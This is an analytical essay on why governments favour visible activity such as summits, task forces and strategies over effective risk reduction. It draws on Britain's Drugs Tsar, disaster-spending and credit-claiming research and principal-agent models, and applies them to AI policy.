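# Bureaucratic incentives to show activity in responding to emerging technology risks

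## What the claim says and what would test it

Governments usually respond to a new technological danger with visible activity, meaning action that outsiders can easily observe, whatever its effect on the risk. Examples include summits, declarations, task forces and published strategies. Critics of government policy on artificial intelligence (AI) often say that officials produce visible activity because it benefits them politically, and that the danger remains largely unchanged. The complaint is much older than AI, and some of its most useful vocabulary comes from a study of British drugs policy.

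In early 1998 Britain's Labour government, less than a year in office, appointed Keith Hellawell, a former chief constable, to the new post of UK Anti-Drugs Co-ordinator. The press called him the Drugs Tsar. More than 200 people had applied, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1999), the official record of the British parliament. The journalist Kathy Marks reported in *This man is paid pounds 106,000 a year to stop Britain's youth* (1999) that the job paid £106,000 a year but came with no budget, no independence and no real power. One observer told her that the government had shifted the embarrassment of a failing policy onto Hellawell, who served well enough as a figurehead.

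Allan McConnell, a political scientist at the University of Sydney, uses the appointment to illustrate what he calls a placebo policy, which a government makes partly to show that it has a policy, and not to treat the causes of the problem. He argues that governments adopt placebos when they are in a policy trap, where the public expects more of them than they can deliver. Ministers did not know how to get rid of heroin, but they could not tell voters that it was beyond the government's control. A placebo is often the least risky option. Since the wish to show activity need only be part of the motive, a placebo policy may still do some good, and proving that ministers wanted to look busy does not prove that the measure failed.

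Governments also create these traps for themselves. Frank Bandau, in *Self-Inflicted Policy Traps and the Politics of Squaring the Circle*, argues that politicians seeking votes or acting on conviction put a proposal on the agenda despite technical and legal objections, and then have to deliver it. His example is Germany's failed road charge. Hellawell's ten-year strategy looks like another example. Its promises for 2008 were to halve the share of under-25s using class A drugs (the most strictly controlled category, which includes heroin and cocaine), halve the availability of those drugs, halve repeat offending by drug users, and have every drug user in treatment.

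Those targets were brave, and to Hellawell's credit most of them were for outcomes, meaning changes in the danger itself or in the ability to detect and reduce it, rather than for outputs, meaning the documents, meetings, organizations or rules a government produces. In *Drug-buster*, Hellawell told David Kidd-Hewitt that the previous strategy required every police force to have a drugs strategy, that every force got one, and that the government then judged them by arrests and seizures. He thought people used these crude measures because they were easy to count.

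Four years later, most of the outcome targets had gone. The magazine Community Care compared the targets after the government revised the strategy in 2002 and found that ministers had dropped the numbers for drug use, availability and reoffending. They kept the number for treatment, which counts people in programmes and so is the closest to an output. Even that count was disputed. In a Commons debate that December, the opposition spokesman Nick Hawkins complained that the government's figure of 118,000 people "in contact with" treatment agencies included far more than those getting intensive rehabilitation (Hansard, 2002). The minister responsible, Bob Ainsworth, had told parliament in January that the government had made good progress in setting up programmes, while drug use in the general population was stable (Hansard). Later in December, he denied abandoning any targets but said some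 had been "aspirational" (Hansard, 2002).

The Drugs Tsar was at most partly a placebo. Hellawell got £217 million from the Treasury, which is a lot for a figurehead, and his strategy introduced a penalty that obliged offenders to undergo drug treatment. His deputy, Mike Trace, later told The Independent that it had been a good plan with real achievements before politics took over, though Trace was defending his own work. Anyone who uses the case as proof of empty gesture has to explain away the money and the new penalty.

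### Where the idea comes from

The American political scientist Murray Edelman, in *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960), asked why large groups stay quiet while others with opposing interests win the fights over business regulation. He objected to the usual answer, apathy, because observers can see that a group is quiet but cannot see its state of mind. People may be quiet because they do not care, because they see no hope, or because they have got what they wanted, which may have been a symbol. Edelman separated an interest in resources, meaning goods or the freedom to act, from an interest in symbols which suggest that somebody is suppressing a threat. The same law can give the public the symbol and the regulated industry the resources.

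In a passage quoted by the economics site Econlib (2010), Edelman goes further and argues that reassuring symbols allow organised groups to claim more than they could have without them. His example is the Federal Communications Commission, the American broadcasting regulator, which was most emphatic about public service when it was letting ownership in an area become more concentrated. On this account, reassurance does harm because it placates people who would otherwise have objected.

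McConnell's version is milder, because his government need not be taking anything from anyone. It is stuck and chooses the least risky way out. Laurie Boussaguet and Florence Faucher, who studied how European leaders handled terrorist attacks and the Covid-19 pandemic, move further from Edelman in *Symbolic Policy* (2024). They accept that policies shape what people believe and expect. But they object that Edelman turns leaders into self-interested manipulators, which is odd for a writer who rejected theories of calculating, instrumental actors. They also object that researchers often define a symbolic policy as one that fails to solve the problem, which rules out ever finding one that worked. Their counterexample is the European welfare state after 1945, which cut mortality and also taught people to value equality and solidarity.

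The objection applies to the complaint about AI too. If "summit" already means "substitute for regulation", there is nothing left to test.

### Three claims of different strength

People who say that governments prefer looking busy to being useful may mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is the reward claim, that voters, journalists or superiors give officials credit for visible activity whether or not it works. To show this, a researcher has to hold results constant and vary only how visible the effort is. Survey experiments can do this, and elections after disasters sometimes allow it. A penalty for not being seen to act would also support the claim. Boussaguet and Faucher cite President George W. Bush's failure to land in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, which victims took as an insult, although landing would not have reduced the flooding. Drawing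 on expert testimony, Stephen Barber finds in *Do Nothing* that ministers and permanent officials in Westminster have many incentives to act decisively in public and few to do less. None of this implies neglect, because an official can also get credit for a visible measure that works.

The preference claim, that officials choose a more visible option over a more effective one, is harder to establish. Testing it requires an alternative that was within the government's powers and budget, and that officials at the time had reason to think would reduce the danger more. Comparing a summit with an ideal treaty that no minister had the chance to sign does not meet that standard. Rejected budget bids would be good evidence, as would internal advice that recommended the less visible measure and was overruled. In the drugs case, treatment is a candidate for that measure. In the December 2002 debate,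 Chris Mullin, who chaired the Commons home affairs committee, cited Home Office research finding that every £1 spent on treatment saved about £3 in criminal justice costs. But Hellawell, whose appointment was the visible measure, was himself shifting the emphasis towards education and rehabilitation, which makes it harder to argue that ministers chose visibility over effectiveness.

The replacement claim is that visible activity takes the place of effective action, so that without the summit something better would have happened, or the same thing would have happened sooner. It is the strongest of the claims, and most of the alarm depends on it. Replacement could happen in several ways. Public pressure may drop once people believe that somebody is in charge. Preparing the event may occupy the staff who would have drafted the rules. Legislators may point to the announcement as a reason to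 wait. Each of these would leave evidence, such as a measured fall in public demand for rules, or a bill that was moving before the announcement and was stopped after it by people who gave the announcement as their reason. Comparisons between similar countries would also help.

Nobody can directly observe what would have happened without the summit. Boussaguet and Faucher think it impossible to prove that a policy decision caused a change in public attitudes, and they suggest comparing the reaction that leaders expected with the one they got. Their view seems too pessimistic for single messages, because researchers can test these by assigning them at random in a survey. It is about right for a whole summit, so confident statements that a summit "delayed regulation by two years", or that it did not, deserve suspicion.

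### Other explanations for the same behaviour

If a government holds a summit and the danger does not shrink, a wish to look active would explain this, but so would at least four other things.

A government that is honestly uncertain about what works will consult, commission and convene because it does not know what else to do, and from outside this looks exactly like stalling. Mullin's committee held 11 evidence sessions with 45 witnesses, read more than 200 written submissions, and found what he called "an absolute difference of opinion" among doctors, police and social workers alike. A government that is really uncertain should later build in ways of learning, such as trials and measurements, and change course when the results arrive, while one that only wants to look active has little reason to check. Britain's 2002 revision passes that test reasonably well, since it followed the committee's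 inquiry and put more money and emphasis into treatment and harm reduction.

Rivalry between great powers is another possible explanation for weak commitments. A government that expects a competitor to race ahead will refuse to bind its own companies, but it can still sign a statement that binds nobody. The result resembles a placebo even if no voter hears about it. If this explanation is right, commitments should get firmer when the rival accepts the same terms, and countries outside the race should be readier to accept strict rules because they have less to lose.

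Industry influence is hard to separate from officials' desire to look active, because in Edelman's theory the two work together. The public gets symbolic reassurance while companies keep their freedom. Comparing drafts can help distinguish the two explanations. Officials who only want public approval have no particular reason to care which of the less noticed clauses survive. If companies are shaping the text, the deleted clauses should be the ones that would have cost them money, and there should be letters and meetings between companies and officials about those clauses.

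The last rival is plain inaction. The government does nothing much about the danger, and the summit is beside the point. Allan McConnell and Paul 't Hart, in *Understanding Policy Vacuums*, point out that the public tends to treat non-intervention as negligence, although a government may have sound reasons to wait for evidence or support. Inaction can be good policy and bad politics at once. They distinguish five types, which Bob Hudson, in *'Why don't they do something about it?'* (2021), applies to Britain during the pandemic:

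| Type of inaction | Why the government does not act | British example |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated | It waits on purpose, for evidence or for tactical reasons | Ministers said they were awaiting vital Covid-19 data |
| Ideological | It thinks the job belongs to markets or to someone else | Ministers told businesses to sort out their own skills shortages |
| Imposed | It lacks the political, financial or legal power | Unlikely at home, given the powers in the Coronavirus Act 2020 |
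| Reluctant | It lacks the money, people or other means | Unlikely at home, for the same reason |
| Inadvertent | It fails to understand the information it has | Possibly the intelligence on the withdrawal from Afghanistan |

Hudson admits that the types are hard to tell apart from outside, because waiting for data can be either prudence or a ploy. The distinction still matters when judging a summit. A country without a major AI company may be inactive because it has no means to act, in which case it would be a mistake to blame its ministers' vanity.

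Hudson's article is also a reason for caution about the reward claim. He quotes the former chancellor George Osborne, who said that fixing social care would be "incredibly unpopular" and that delaying it was much more straightforward politically. Barber's hyperactive Westminster and Osborne's procrastinating one can be the same place, probably because announcing a review carries almost no political risk for a minister, while changing who pays for old people's care makes enemies. A government can therefore launch many initiatives on a subject while putting off reform. If this is right, the incentives favour visible activity that provokes little opposition, and a visible measure that carries serious political risk needs some other explanation.

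### What symbols can do

A gesture that takes little effort may still achieve something. Boussaguet and Faucher review American research that found that public attention to a subject rises when the president mentions it, even in vague terms and without any new policy. The effect lasts longest in foreign affairs. When few voters have heard of a danger, all further steps may depend on first getting it onto the agenda.

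Symbols also help people coordinate. Some governments will act only if they expect others to act, and a public meeting lets each of them see who else has turned up. The organisation theorists James March and Johan Olsen argued more broadly that symbolic language binds a society together. Erik Oddvar Eriksen (1987), in *Symbols, Stratagems, and Legitimacy in Political Analysis*, replied that they had left out the moral justification of power, which rests on argument and not on feeling. His point is fair, since a ceremony can unite people behind a policy without giving them any reason to think it is good.

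Symbolic measures with almost no practical content can also have large political consequences that their proponents did not expect. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, President François Hollande proposed a constitutional change that would strip convicted terrorists with dual nationality of their French citizenship. The law already allowed this in practice, polls showed wide support, and his advisers apparently expected little trouble. According to Boussaguet and Faucher, the proposal split Hollande's majority and led to his justice minister's resignation before he withdrew it. Symbolic gestures also lose their effect when repeated. By the time of the Nice attack in July 2016, opinion research showed a risk of backlash, and the government deliberately kept its ceremonies modest, but the crowd still booed the prime minister.

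Much of the argument about visible activity and AI concerns the international AI summits. The first was held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, followed by summits in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. *Switzerland to Host 2027 World AI Summit in Geneva* (2026) reported that India has handed the series on to Switzerland, and La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) gives the dates of the Geneva summit as 21 and 22 June 2027.

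## Why visible effort pays politically

A government that hosts an AI summit presumably expects some credit for it. Political scientists have studied whether voters give credit for visible effort, but mostly in areas other than AI, such as crop losses, flood defences and the press releases of American members of Congress.

### Relief and preparedness

The most often cited study, *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009), examines two kinds of US federal spending on natural disasters. Relief pays for damage after the event, for example by compensating farmers for lost crops. Preparedness spending goes to work done beforehand, such as flood control, hazard maps and contingency plans. The study compares both kinds of spending in each county with that county's results in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, counting the money spent in the three years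 before each vote. It controls for whatever is constant about a county and whatever affected the whole country in a given year, so the estimates are based on changes in spending within the same county.

Relief spending won votes for the president's party. Raising it from $1 to $10 per resident in a county would increase the party's expected vote share there by about 0.77 percentage points, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative but statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the difference between the two effects was statistically significant.

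This matters because preparedness appears to save more than it costs. Healy and Malhotra compared the damage in each county with what the government had spent on preparedness there over the two previous election cycles. An extra 1% of preparedness spending was associated with about 0.1% less damage. Because damage averaged $47 billion per cycle and preparedness cost only about $670 million over two cycles, each dollar saved about $7 within a single cycle, and about $15 in total after allowing for interest and wear. Their standard error implies a wide 95% range for the $7 figure, roughly $1.60 to $13, but even the low end exceeds the dollar spent. The next project funded would probably do less good than the average one.

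The government behaved much as these incentives would suggest. From 1985 to 2004 it spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. In the years before the 1988 election it spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief. By 2004 this had fallen to 5 cents. Counties also received about 1.8% more relief for each extra percentage point of the vote they had given the president's party at the previous election. Preparedness spending showed no such pattern. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) told Healy and Malhotra that the emphasis had moved to relief partly because critics of the response to the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew had focused on the failure to help victims afterwards.

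This comes close to supporting the claim that officials choose a more visible option over a more effective one. Preparedness was a legal and inexpensive alternative, but we lack evidence that officials knew at the time how effective it was.

It is less clear that visibility explains the votes. When Healy and Malhotra divided relief into payments to individuals and money for collective purposes, such as clearing debris, only the payments to individuals won votes, even though clearing debris is highly visible. Large preparedness projects, which people should notice more easily, did no better than small ones. Finishing a project within a single presidential term, when the president could most easily claim credit, did not help either. They had no measure of media coverage, so visibility may matter in ways they could not test, but the safest reading is that voters reward benefits they personally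 receive. Those benefits are real, since a payment for a lost crop leaves a farmer better off.

The study only partly supports the case against AI summits. It supports the view that quiet prevention wins few votes, but it gives little reason to think that public ceremonies win many, because voters don't receive money from a summit.

### Prevention that voters can see

More recent work disputes the claim that voters undervalue disaster prevention. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) point out that Healy and Malhotra measured election results and didn't ask people what they wanted. In their own surveys, conducted in 2021 and 2023, a large majority of Americans supported more spending on prevention, even when it meant higher taxes or cuts to other programmes. Most preferred prevention to relief, and respondents rewarded hypothetical candidates more for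 prevention than for relief.

People in surveys like to sound responsible, so Gilens and colleagues tested whether respondents' support for prevention was real. They gave respondents arguments for putting relief first, and support for prevention held up. Many respondents also brought up prevention in their own words before any question had mentioned it. Ballot measures on disaster prevention passed about as often as others, and in the one case where the researchers found a poll from before the vote, the poll was close to the result. The survey samples came from an online panel rather than a random draw, but this weakness doesn't affect the ballot measure results.

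In an earlier experiment, Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino asked a national sample to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. According to Gilens and colleagues, the median respondent gave 48% to preparedness, and more than 60% would have spent between $2 million and $14 million on a dam that prevented $20 million of flood damage. Bechtel and Mannino were trying to explain why people oppose preparedness. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) reports their conclusion that opponents lacked information or had misunderstood the advantages, and that a lack of personal experience with disasters was not the cause. Gilens and colleagues interpret the same answers as public support for preparedness. Their interpretation is more convincing, because the median of 48% is far above the actual federal share in Healy and Malhotra's data, where preparedness received about 6%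 of combined spending on preparedness and relief.

Both studies can be right, because voters who want prevention can't reward it if they don't know it happened. In the surveys, respondents see the candidates' records beside their names, and a ballot measure describes what it will pay for. The voters in Healy and Malhotra's counties had to find out for themselves that somebody had updated a flood map. Relief, by contrast, arrives after an event that has been on the news for a week.

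Politicians may be reducing the credit that voters give for prevention. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a brief on research by Sarah Anderson, Rob DeLeo and Kristin Taylor, reports that legislators typically believe the public cares more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one. A legislator who believes this has little reason to advertise prevention. Voters then don't hear about it and give no credit for it, which makes the legislator's belief look correct.

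Preparedness work may win votes when it is publicised. In the late 1990s, FEMA's Project Impact gave grants of $500,000 or $1 million to 57 communities and involved local businesses and community leaders in the work. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the change in vote share for the Democrats, who held the presidency, was 1.9 percentage points more favourable in these counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this result only suggestive, since FEMA chose the communities and other differences between the counties could explain it. If the effect is real, voters can reward a preparedness programme they know about, and the visible effort they reward can also be useful.

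### Claiming credit

The disaster studies cannot show whether officials get credit for visible activity regardless of its results, because relief and preparedness differ in many ways besides visibility. Experiments on credit claiming come closer. *How Words and Money Cultivate a Personal Vote* (2012), by Justin Grimmer, Solomon Messing and Sean Westwood, examines how constituents respond when members of the US House of Representatives announce federal spending in their districts and take credit for it. The study combined a large collection of press releases with experiments that varied what people read. Constituents responded more to the number of announcements than to the amount of money claimed.

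This is good evidence that visible effort is rewarded politically. A legislator with one large grant gains more by announcing it in five instalments than by securing a second grant. It also suggests why a government might separately announce a task force, its members, its work plan and its first meeting. However, Grimmer and colleagues studied grants that voters like, and the same may not hold for a subject that voters fear or distrust.

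Experiments also differ from elections in that every participant reads the message, whereas most voters do not. *Credit Claiming and Accountability for Legislative Effectiveness* (Simas, Kistner and colleagues, 2025) notes that the internet has made it easier than ever for legislators to advertise their achievements, yet constituents know little about how effective their representatives are, and the more effective ones do no better in general elections. The paper offers two possible explanations. Voters may never see the claims, or they may not believe them because ineffective legislators can make the same claims.

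Either explanation limits how much political support visible activity can win. If voters doubt the claims, a minister's tenth announcement on AI should persuade fewer people than the first. If voters don't see the claims, an official needs something large enough to make the evening news, and a summit of heads of government is more likely to do that than a technical standard. When effectiveness brings no electoral advantage, a legislator also loses little electorally by spending an afternoon on a press release instead of amending a bill.

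### "Do something"

Voters often want somebody to deal with a problem but have no firm view on how. *Do something politics and double peaked policy preferences* (Egan, 2014) used specially designed national surveys to show that such voters' policy preferences have an unusual shape, with two peaks.

Egan found that when people think current policy is handling a problem badly, many of them prefer both a liberal and a conservative alternative to the moderate status quo. Their preferences have two peaks, with a dip at current policy. Political scientists usually assume a single peak, with each voter liking policies less the further they are from a favourite point on the left-right scale. Two-peaked preferences are less common where people disagree about the goal itself, and more common after events that make the problem seem more serious.

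The shape of voters' preferences affects whether any option can win a stable majority. If everyone's preferences have a single peak, the median voter's position beats any other in a head-to-head vote, so politicians know which position to take. One voter with two peaks can be enough to leave no such position. For example, three voters might be choosing between a left-wing reform, a right-wing reform and the status quo. Anna prefers the left-wing reform, then the status quo, then the right-wing reform. Ben prefers the status quo, then the right-wing reform, then the left-wing reform. Carla wants something done, so she prefers the right-wing reform, then the left-wing reform, then the status quo. Every option then loses to another by two votes to one, because the left-wing reform beats the status quo, the status quo beats the right-wing reform, and the right-wing reform beats the left-wing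 reform.

A politician facing this electorate learns that people are unhappy with the status quo, but learns very little about what to put in its place. A visible measure that commits the government to neither side is an obvious way to respond. This is an inference from Egan's result, not part of it. His respondents preferred real policies to the status quo, and he did not find that a gesture would have satisfied them.

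Polls suggest the public feels similarly about AI. The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 58% of American adults worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, and only 9% preferred to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Both polls predate the rapid advances of 2026, so the exact percentages may have changed.

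These majorities asked for rules, and a non-binding summit declaration does not meet that demand. A government that offers one is betting that voters will not notice the difference or will not mind. This may be a fairly good bet, because it is easy to tell a pollster that AI needs rules, but much harder to say which rules or to find out later whether the government wrote them. Experiments on trust can test whether pledges reduce the demand for regulation.

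### When voters can see only half the work

*Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) shows that sensible voters, not only inattentive ones, can push a government into favouring visible effort.

His model has three players: voters, a government and a terrorist organisation. The government can spend on two kinds of counterterrorism. Some measures, such as passenger screening at airports, are visible to voters but block only one method of attack. Others, such as infiltrating a terrorist group, help against every method, but voters cannot see them. The government also wants to keep some resources for its own purposes, which economists call rent-seeking.

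Voters first decide, in effect, what they will demand in return for re-election. The government then divides up its resources. The terrorists look at the defences and choose a method of attack, and the voters then re-elect the government or vote it out.

In this account, terrorists respond to a fortified target by moving to another, so each visible barrier protects people less than it appears to. Spending on hidden, general measures would often do more, but voters cannot see it and so cannot reward it. If they trusted the government to do the right thing in secret, it could keep the money for itself. They therefore make re-election depend on protection they can check, and the government supplies more of it than would be best for security.

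Voters have difficulty judging a government's work against terrorism by its results rather than by visible effort. Attacks are rare and partly a matter of luck, so a year without one proves little. The same is true of the most serious dangers from AI, where a government may be able to say that no catastrophe has happened whether it has done everything right or nothing at all.

The distortion depends on a difference between what the government wants and what voters want. It grows when the government puts more weight on rents or cares less about terrorism than voters do. It also grows with the number of methods terrorists can choose from, since each barrier then mostly diverts them to another method. In the model, voters can reduce the distortion by making re-election more attractive, for example by asking less of the government on matters unrelated to security, but they seem unlikely to do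 this deliberately.

The model is theoretical, so it shows that the distortion can occur among sensible people but not how large it is in any real country. Not all of it applies to AI. The terrorists' ability to switch has a counterpart in deliberate misuse, because a criminal blocked by one company's safeguards may try another company's AI model. It has no obvious counterpart in accidents, because they are not planned around a government's defences. The argument about voters applies to both misuse and accidents.

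That half is a special case of a problem that Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). An employee has several tasks, but the employer can measure performance on only some of them. Strong rewards for the measurable tasks then draw effort away from the others, as when teachers whose pay depends on test results neglect whatever the test leaves out. When the unmeasured work is important, the employer may do better to weaken the rewards, or even pay a flat salary. The equivalent for voters would be to give politicians less credit for announcements.

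The argument holds only if the tasks compete for the same time and attention. If visible work makes hidden work easier, rewarding visible work also encourages hidden work. A summit could compete with hidden work by taking the government's few AI experts away from testing models for three months, or it could help by persuading a finance ministry to pay for more experts.

Andrea Prat's *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005) suggests that making the hidden work public could lead to worse decisions. In Prat's model, an expert has private information about which action is best and wants to be thought able. If the employer sees only the consequences, the expert looks able by choosing what works. If the employer also sees the action, the expert may ignore the private information and make a worse choice because it is what an able expert would normally be expected to do.

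A health minister who privately doubts the value of a public information campaign may still run one to look competent. Transparency about consequences does not create this incentive, but the consequences of policies on rare disasters appear late or never. Prat's result is therefore a reason to publish measurements that fall between actions and consequences, such as whether a government's tests detect dangerous behaviour that researchers have planted.

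### An illustration with numbers

None of these models quantifies how much safety a government gives up when it favours visible work, but an invented example gives a rough idea.

Suppose a government has a budget of 10 to divide between visible effort, v, and hidden effort, h, and that this spending reduces risk by √v + 2√h. The square roots mean each additional unit of spending achieves less than the one before, and the 2 makes hidden effort twice as productive as the same amount of visible effort. A government that cares only about risk should divide the budget so that the last unit spent on each kind of effort reduces risk by the same amount. This happens when h is four times v, so the government spends 2 on visible effort and 8 on hidden effort, and reduces risk by √2 + 2√8, or about 7.07.

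If the government also earns political credit of 3√v, it maximises 4√v + 2√h instead of √v + 2√h. This reverses the split, so 8 goes to visible effort and 2 to hidden effort. Risk then falls by only 5.66, which is 80% of the largest possible reduction. If the credit is only √v, the government divides the budget equally and achieves 95% of the largest possible reduction.

| Political credit | Visible effort | Hidden effort | Risk reduction | Share of the best result | Budget needed to match the best result |
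|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 8 | 7.07 | 100% | 10 |
| √v | 5 | 5 | 6.71 | 95% | 11.1 |
| 3√v | 8 | 2 | 5.66 | 80% | 15.6 |

The loss grows faster than the shift that causes it, from 5% when the government moves 3 units out of hidden work to 20% when it moves 6. Near the best split, the units are almost as useful in visible work as in hidden work, and only a large shift leaves hidden work seriously short. A mild preference for visibility is therefore nearly harmless in this example. Anyone who claims that political incentives have ruined a government's policy needs to argue that they are strong, not just show that they exist. Even the government with the strong incentive reduces the risk considerably, although it spends four-fifths of its budget on visible work.

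The example assumes that visible effort does some good. Suppose it does none, so that risk reduction is just 2√h, but the government still earns credit of 3√v. It then spends about 6.9 on visible effort and 3.1 on hidden work, and achieves only 55% of the risk reduction it could have achieved by spending everything on hidden work. The same incentives can therefore do much more damage in one government than in another, depending on how well the visible measures work.

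Credit for results has the opposite effect. In the original example, with credit of 3√v for visible effort, the government might come to care three times as much about risk reduction because voters had found a way to judge it. It would then choose the equal split and keep 95%, even though the credit for visible effort had not changed. The choice depends on the ratio between the two rewards, so a country does not have to stop its politicians from seeking credit for visible effort.

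### Whether visibility brings in more money

Defenders of visible activity can reasonably reply that the example fixes the budget at 10, while a summit or a new post may persuade the treasury to provide more. Britain's Drugs Tsar, for instance, obtained £217 million.

In the example, risk reduction rises with the square root of the budget if the proportions stay the same. To get from 80% back to 100%, an increase by a factor of 1.25, the government would have to multiply the budget by 1.25 squared, raising it from 10 to 15.625. Of this, 12.5 would go to visible effort and 3.125 to hidden effort. With the weaker credit of √v, a budget of about 11.1 would be enough. If the visible measure is useless and the credit strong, the budget would have to more than triple, to 32.5.

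In the 80% case, taxpayers pay 56% more for the same safety. But if the choice is between a badly divided budget of 16 and a well divided budget that no treasury will raise above 10, the badly divided one is slightly better for safety.

Budgets do sometimes jump by this much. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the federal government expanded its grants to fire departments, mostly with terrorism in mind. By Healy and Malhotra's figures, preparedness spending including these grants roughly doubled, from $1.75 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $3.55 before the 2004 election. Without the grants, it fell by two-thirds, from $1.59 to $0.53, apparently because terrorism had displaced preparation for floods, hurricanes and earthquakes. The defenders' reply succeeds only if the extra money that attention brings reaches the danger in question.

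Hurricane Katrina shows that a spectacular event can make a neglected form of prevention popular, even among people who would not directly benefit. In January 2005, experts described the levees of California's Central Valley as a "ticking time bomb", but no large-scale action followed. Katrina struck New Orleans that August. The next year, 64% of California voters backed $4.1 billion of bonds for flood control, including two-thirds of voters in Los Angeles County, where little of the money would be spent. Congress appropriated $3.6 billion for levees and other flood defences.

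The effect faded quickly among the people it concerned most. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern. The difference between the two questions exaggerates the fall but hardly explains all of it. The federal government had started an expanded flood protection programme for the city after Hurricane Betsy in 1965. Its completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was unfinished when Katrina hit.

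When the public is paying attention, a legislature can pass a budget in months, but the work may take decades. A government that wants to use that attention to fund work the public doesn't see should try to secure money for many years while the attention lasts. If funding must be renewed every year, the government will have to keep giving the public something to watch.

### Are the voters reasoning badly?

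Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic because they will not pay for protection before a disaster happens. Their tests found no sign of another kind of myopia, in which voters care more about spending just before an election than about spending a year or two earlier. A group of theorists objects that refusing to pay in advance may be reasonable for people who know little.

In *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?* (2014), Scott Ashworth and Ethan Bueno de Mesquita argue that bad policy is weak evidence of incompetent voters, because politicians adapt to the electorate. If voters become better informed or more rational, politicians change their behaviour too, sometimes in ways that can leave voters worse off.

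Sean Gailmard and John Patty apply this kind of reasoning to disasters in *Preventing Prevention* (2019). Officials usually know more than voters about whether a danger is real, and while some are honest, others like to spend public money for their own ends. A voter who sees an expensive prevention programme cannot easily tell whether it answers a real threat or enriches a contractor. But after a disaster, everyone can see that help is needed.

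This effect can be large. Suppose 80 of 100 officials are honest and the danger is real one time in five. Honest officials spend on prevention only when the danger is real, so on average 16 of them spend, while all 20 self-serving officials spend regardless. When a voter sees an official spend on prevention, the chance that the official is honest therefore drops from 80% to 44% (16 of 36). After a disaster, the chance stays at 80% when the voter sees an official provide relief, because all 100 officials do so.

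An honest official who knows that voters see prevention as a sign of self-interest may avoid it to stay in office. If many honest officials do this, prevention becomes a stronger sign of self-interest, and voters have more reason to be suspicious. The levee then goes unbuilt even though voters and officials are all acting sensibly.

This account leads to different advice from Bueno de Mesquita's. In his model voters cannot see the effort, whereas here they can see it but cannot tell whether it is needed. More publicity for the programme would therefore not help, and might do harm, but credible evidence of the danger would help. If a source that voters trust confirms that the threat is real, all 80 honest officials can spend on prevention without it counting against them. California's vote on its levees after Katrina fits this account rather well.

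Gilens and colleagues found majority support for prevention even among people who distrust the government, the group that should reject it if suspicion of officials were the main obstacle. Suspicion also doesn't easily explain why, in Healy and Malhotra's data, relief money won votes only when it went directly to individuals. After a hurricane, the need to clear debris is as obvious as the need to compensate a farmer.

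## What officials and agencies are judged on

Voters judge presidents and ministers, but most of the civil servants who write the strategies, invite the summit guests and staff the task forces never face an election. If they also favour visible activity, the reward for it must come from inside government.

### From a demand to a document

Barber thinks British government suffers from "initiativitus", based partly on his interviews with three insiders. Peter Lilley held Treasury posts under Margaret Thatcher and sat in John Major's cabinet. Jill Rutter was a senior civil servant in the Treasury and the Number 10 Policy Unit. Margaret Hodge was a minister for most of the Blair and Brown years and later chaired the Commons Public Accounts Committee, which scrutinises spending.

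Together, their accounts describe a sequence in which an accident or a newspaper campaign convinces a minister that the government has to respond, the minister asks officials for proposals, and the officials come back with a numbered list. Lilley, then a junior parliamentary aide, noticed in the 1980s that the list never included doing nothing. He suggested adding it, and for a while his department put "Lilley's Option" on its agendas. He also noticed that officials explained in great detail how each proposed change would work to ministers who often didn't understand the existing system, which biased the comparison in favor of the change.

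Rutter thinks an official needs courage to object at this point, especially when ministers already suspect the civil service of obstruction. In 1997 Gordon Brown, three days into his job as chancellor, wanted to take banking supervision away from the Bank of England. The Treasury's most senior official, Terry Burns, advised him to go more slowly. By Rutter's account, Brown sidelined Burns for the next year, and other officials took this as a warning against objecting.

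A law needs parliamentary time, which departments compete for, and a new programme needs money from the Treasury. Without either, officials can still write a strategy, hold a meeting or set up a task force with members borrowed from other offices. So when a minister wants a response within weeks, these are often all that officials can deliver. The announcement may also promise a report by a certain date, which gives officials the next thing to produce.

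Career incentives also favour visible activity. Lilley pointed out that a minister who stops a dreadful policy gets no recognition, because nobody sees it fail. Hodge said that senior civil servants make their names with initiatives rather than by running existing programmes better. She usually expected about a year in a post and tried to do as much as she could, but later decided that she had achieved nothing by attempting so much. She didn't limit herself to seven priorities until her last job. She didn't fully accept Barber's explanation, saying that fear of losing her post in a reshuffle made her nervous but did not particularly push her to act.

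Three interviews about one country are limited evidence, and the memories are old. Rutter, for example, places the Piper Alpha oil platform explosion in the summer of 1987, when it happened in July 1988. But the interviewees, a Conservative, a Labour politician and a civil servant, broadly agreed despite having little reason to. John Manzoni, a former BP executive, told MPs much the same a month after becoming chief executive of the civil service in 2014, when he said he thought Whitehall was doing 30% too much.

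### Work and results that managers cannot see

Government managers also have to judge their staff, which is very hard for some kinds of work. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted agencies by whether managers can see what their staff do and whether they can see what the work achieves. Wilson wrote long before governments worried about advanced AI, so the last column below extends his scheme.

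| Type of agency | Can managers see the work? | Can they see the results? | Example | Comparable AI work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | Paying state pensions | Checking that companies file incident reports on time |
| Procedural | Yes | No | An army in peacetime | Testing models for dangerous abilities |
| Craft | No | Yes | An army at war | Tracing the source of an AI-assisted cyberattack |
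| Coping | No | No | Diplomacy | Persuading other governments to take precautions |

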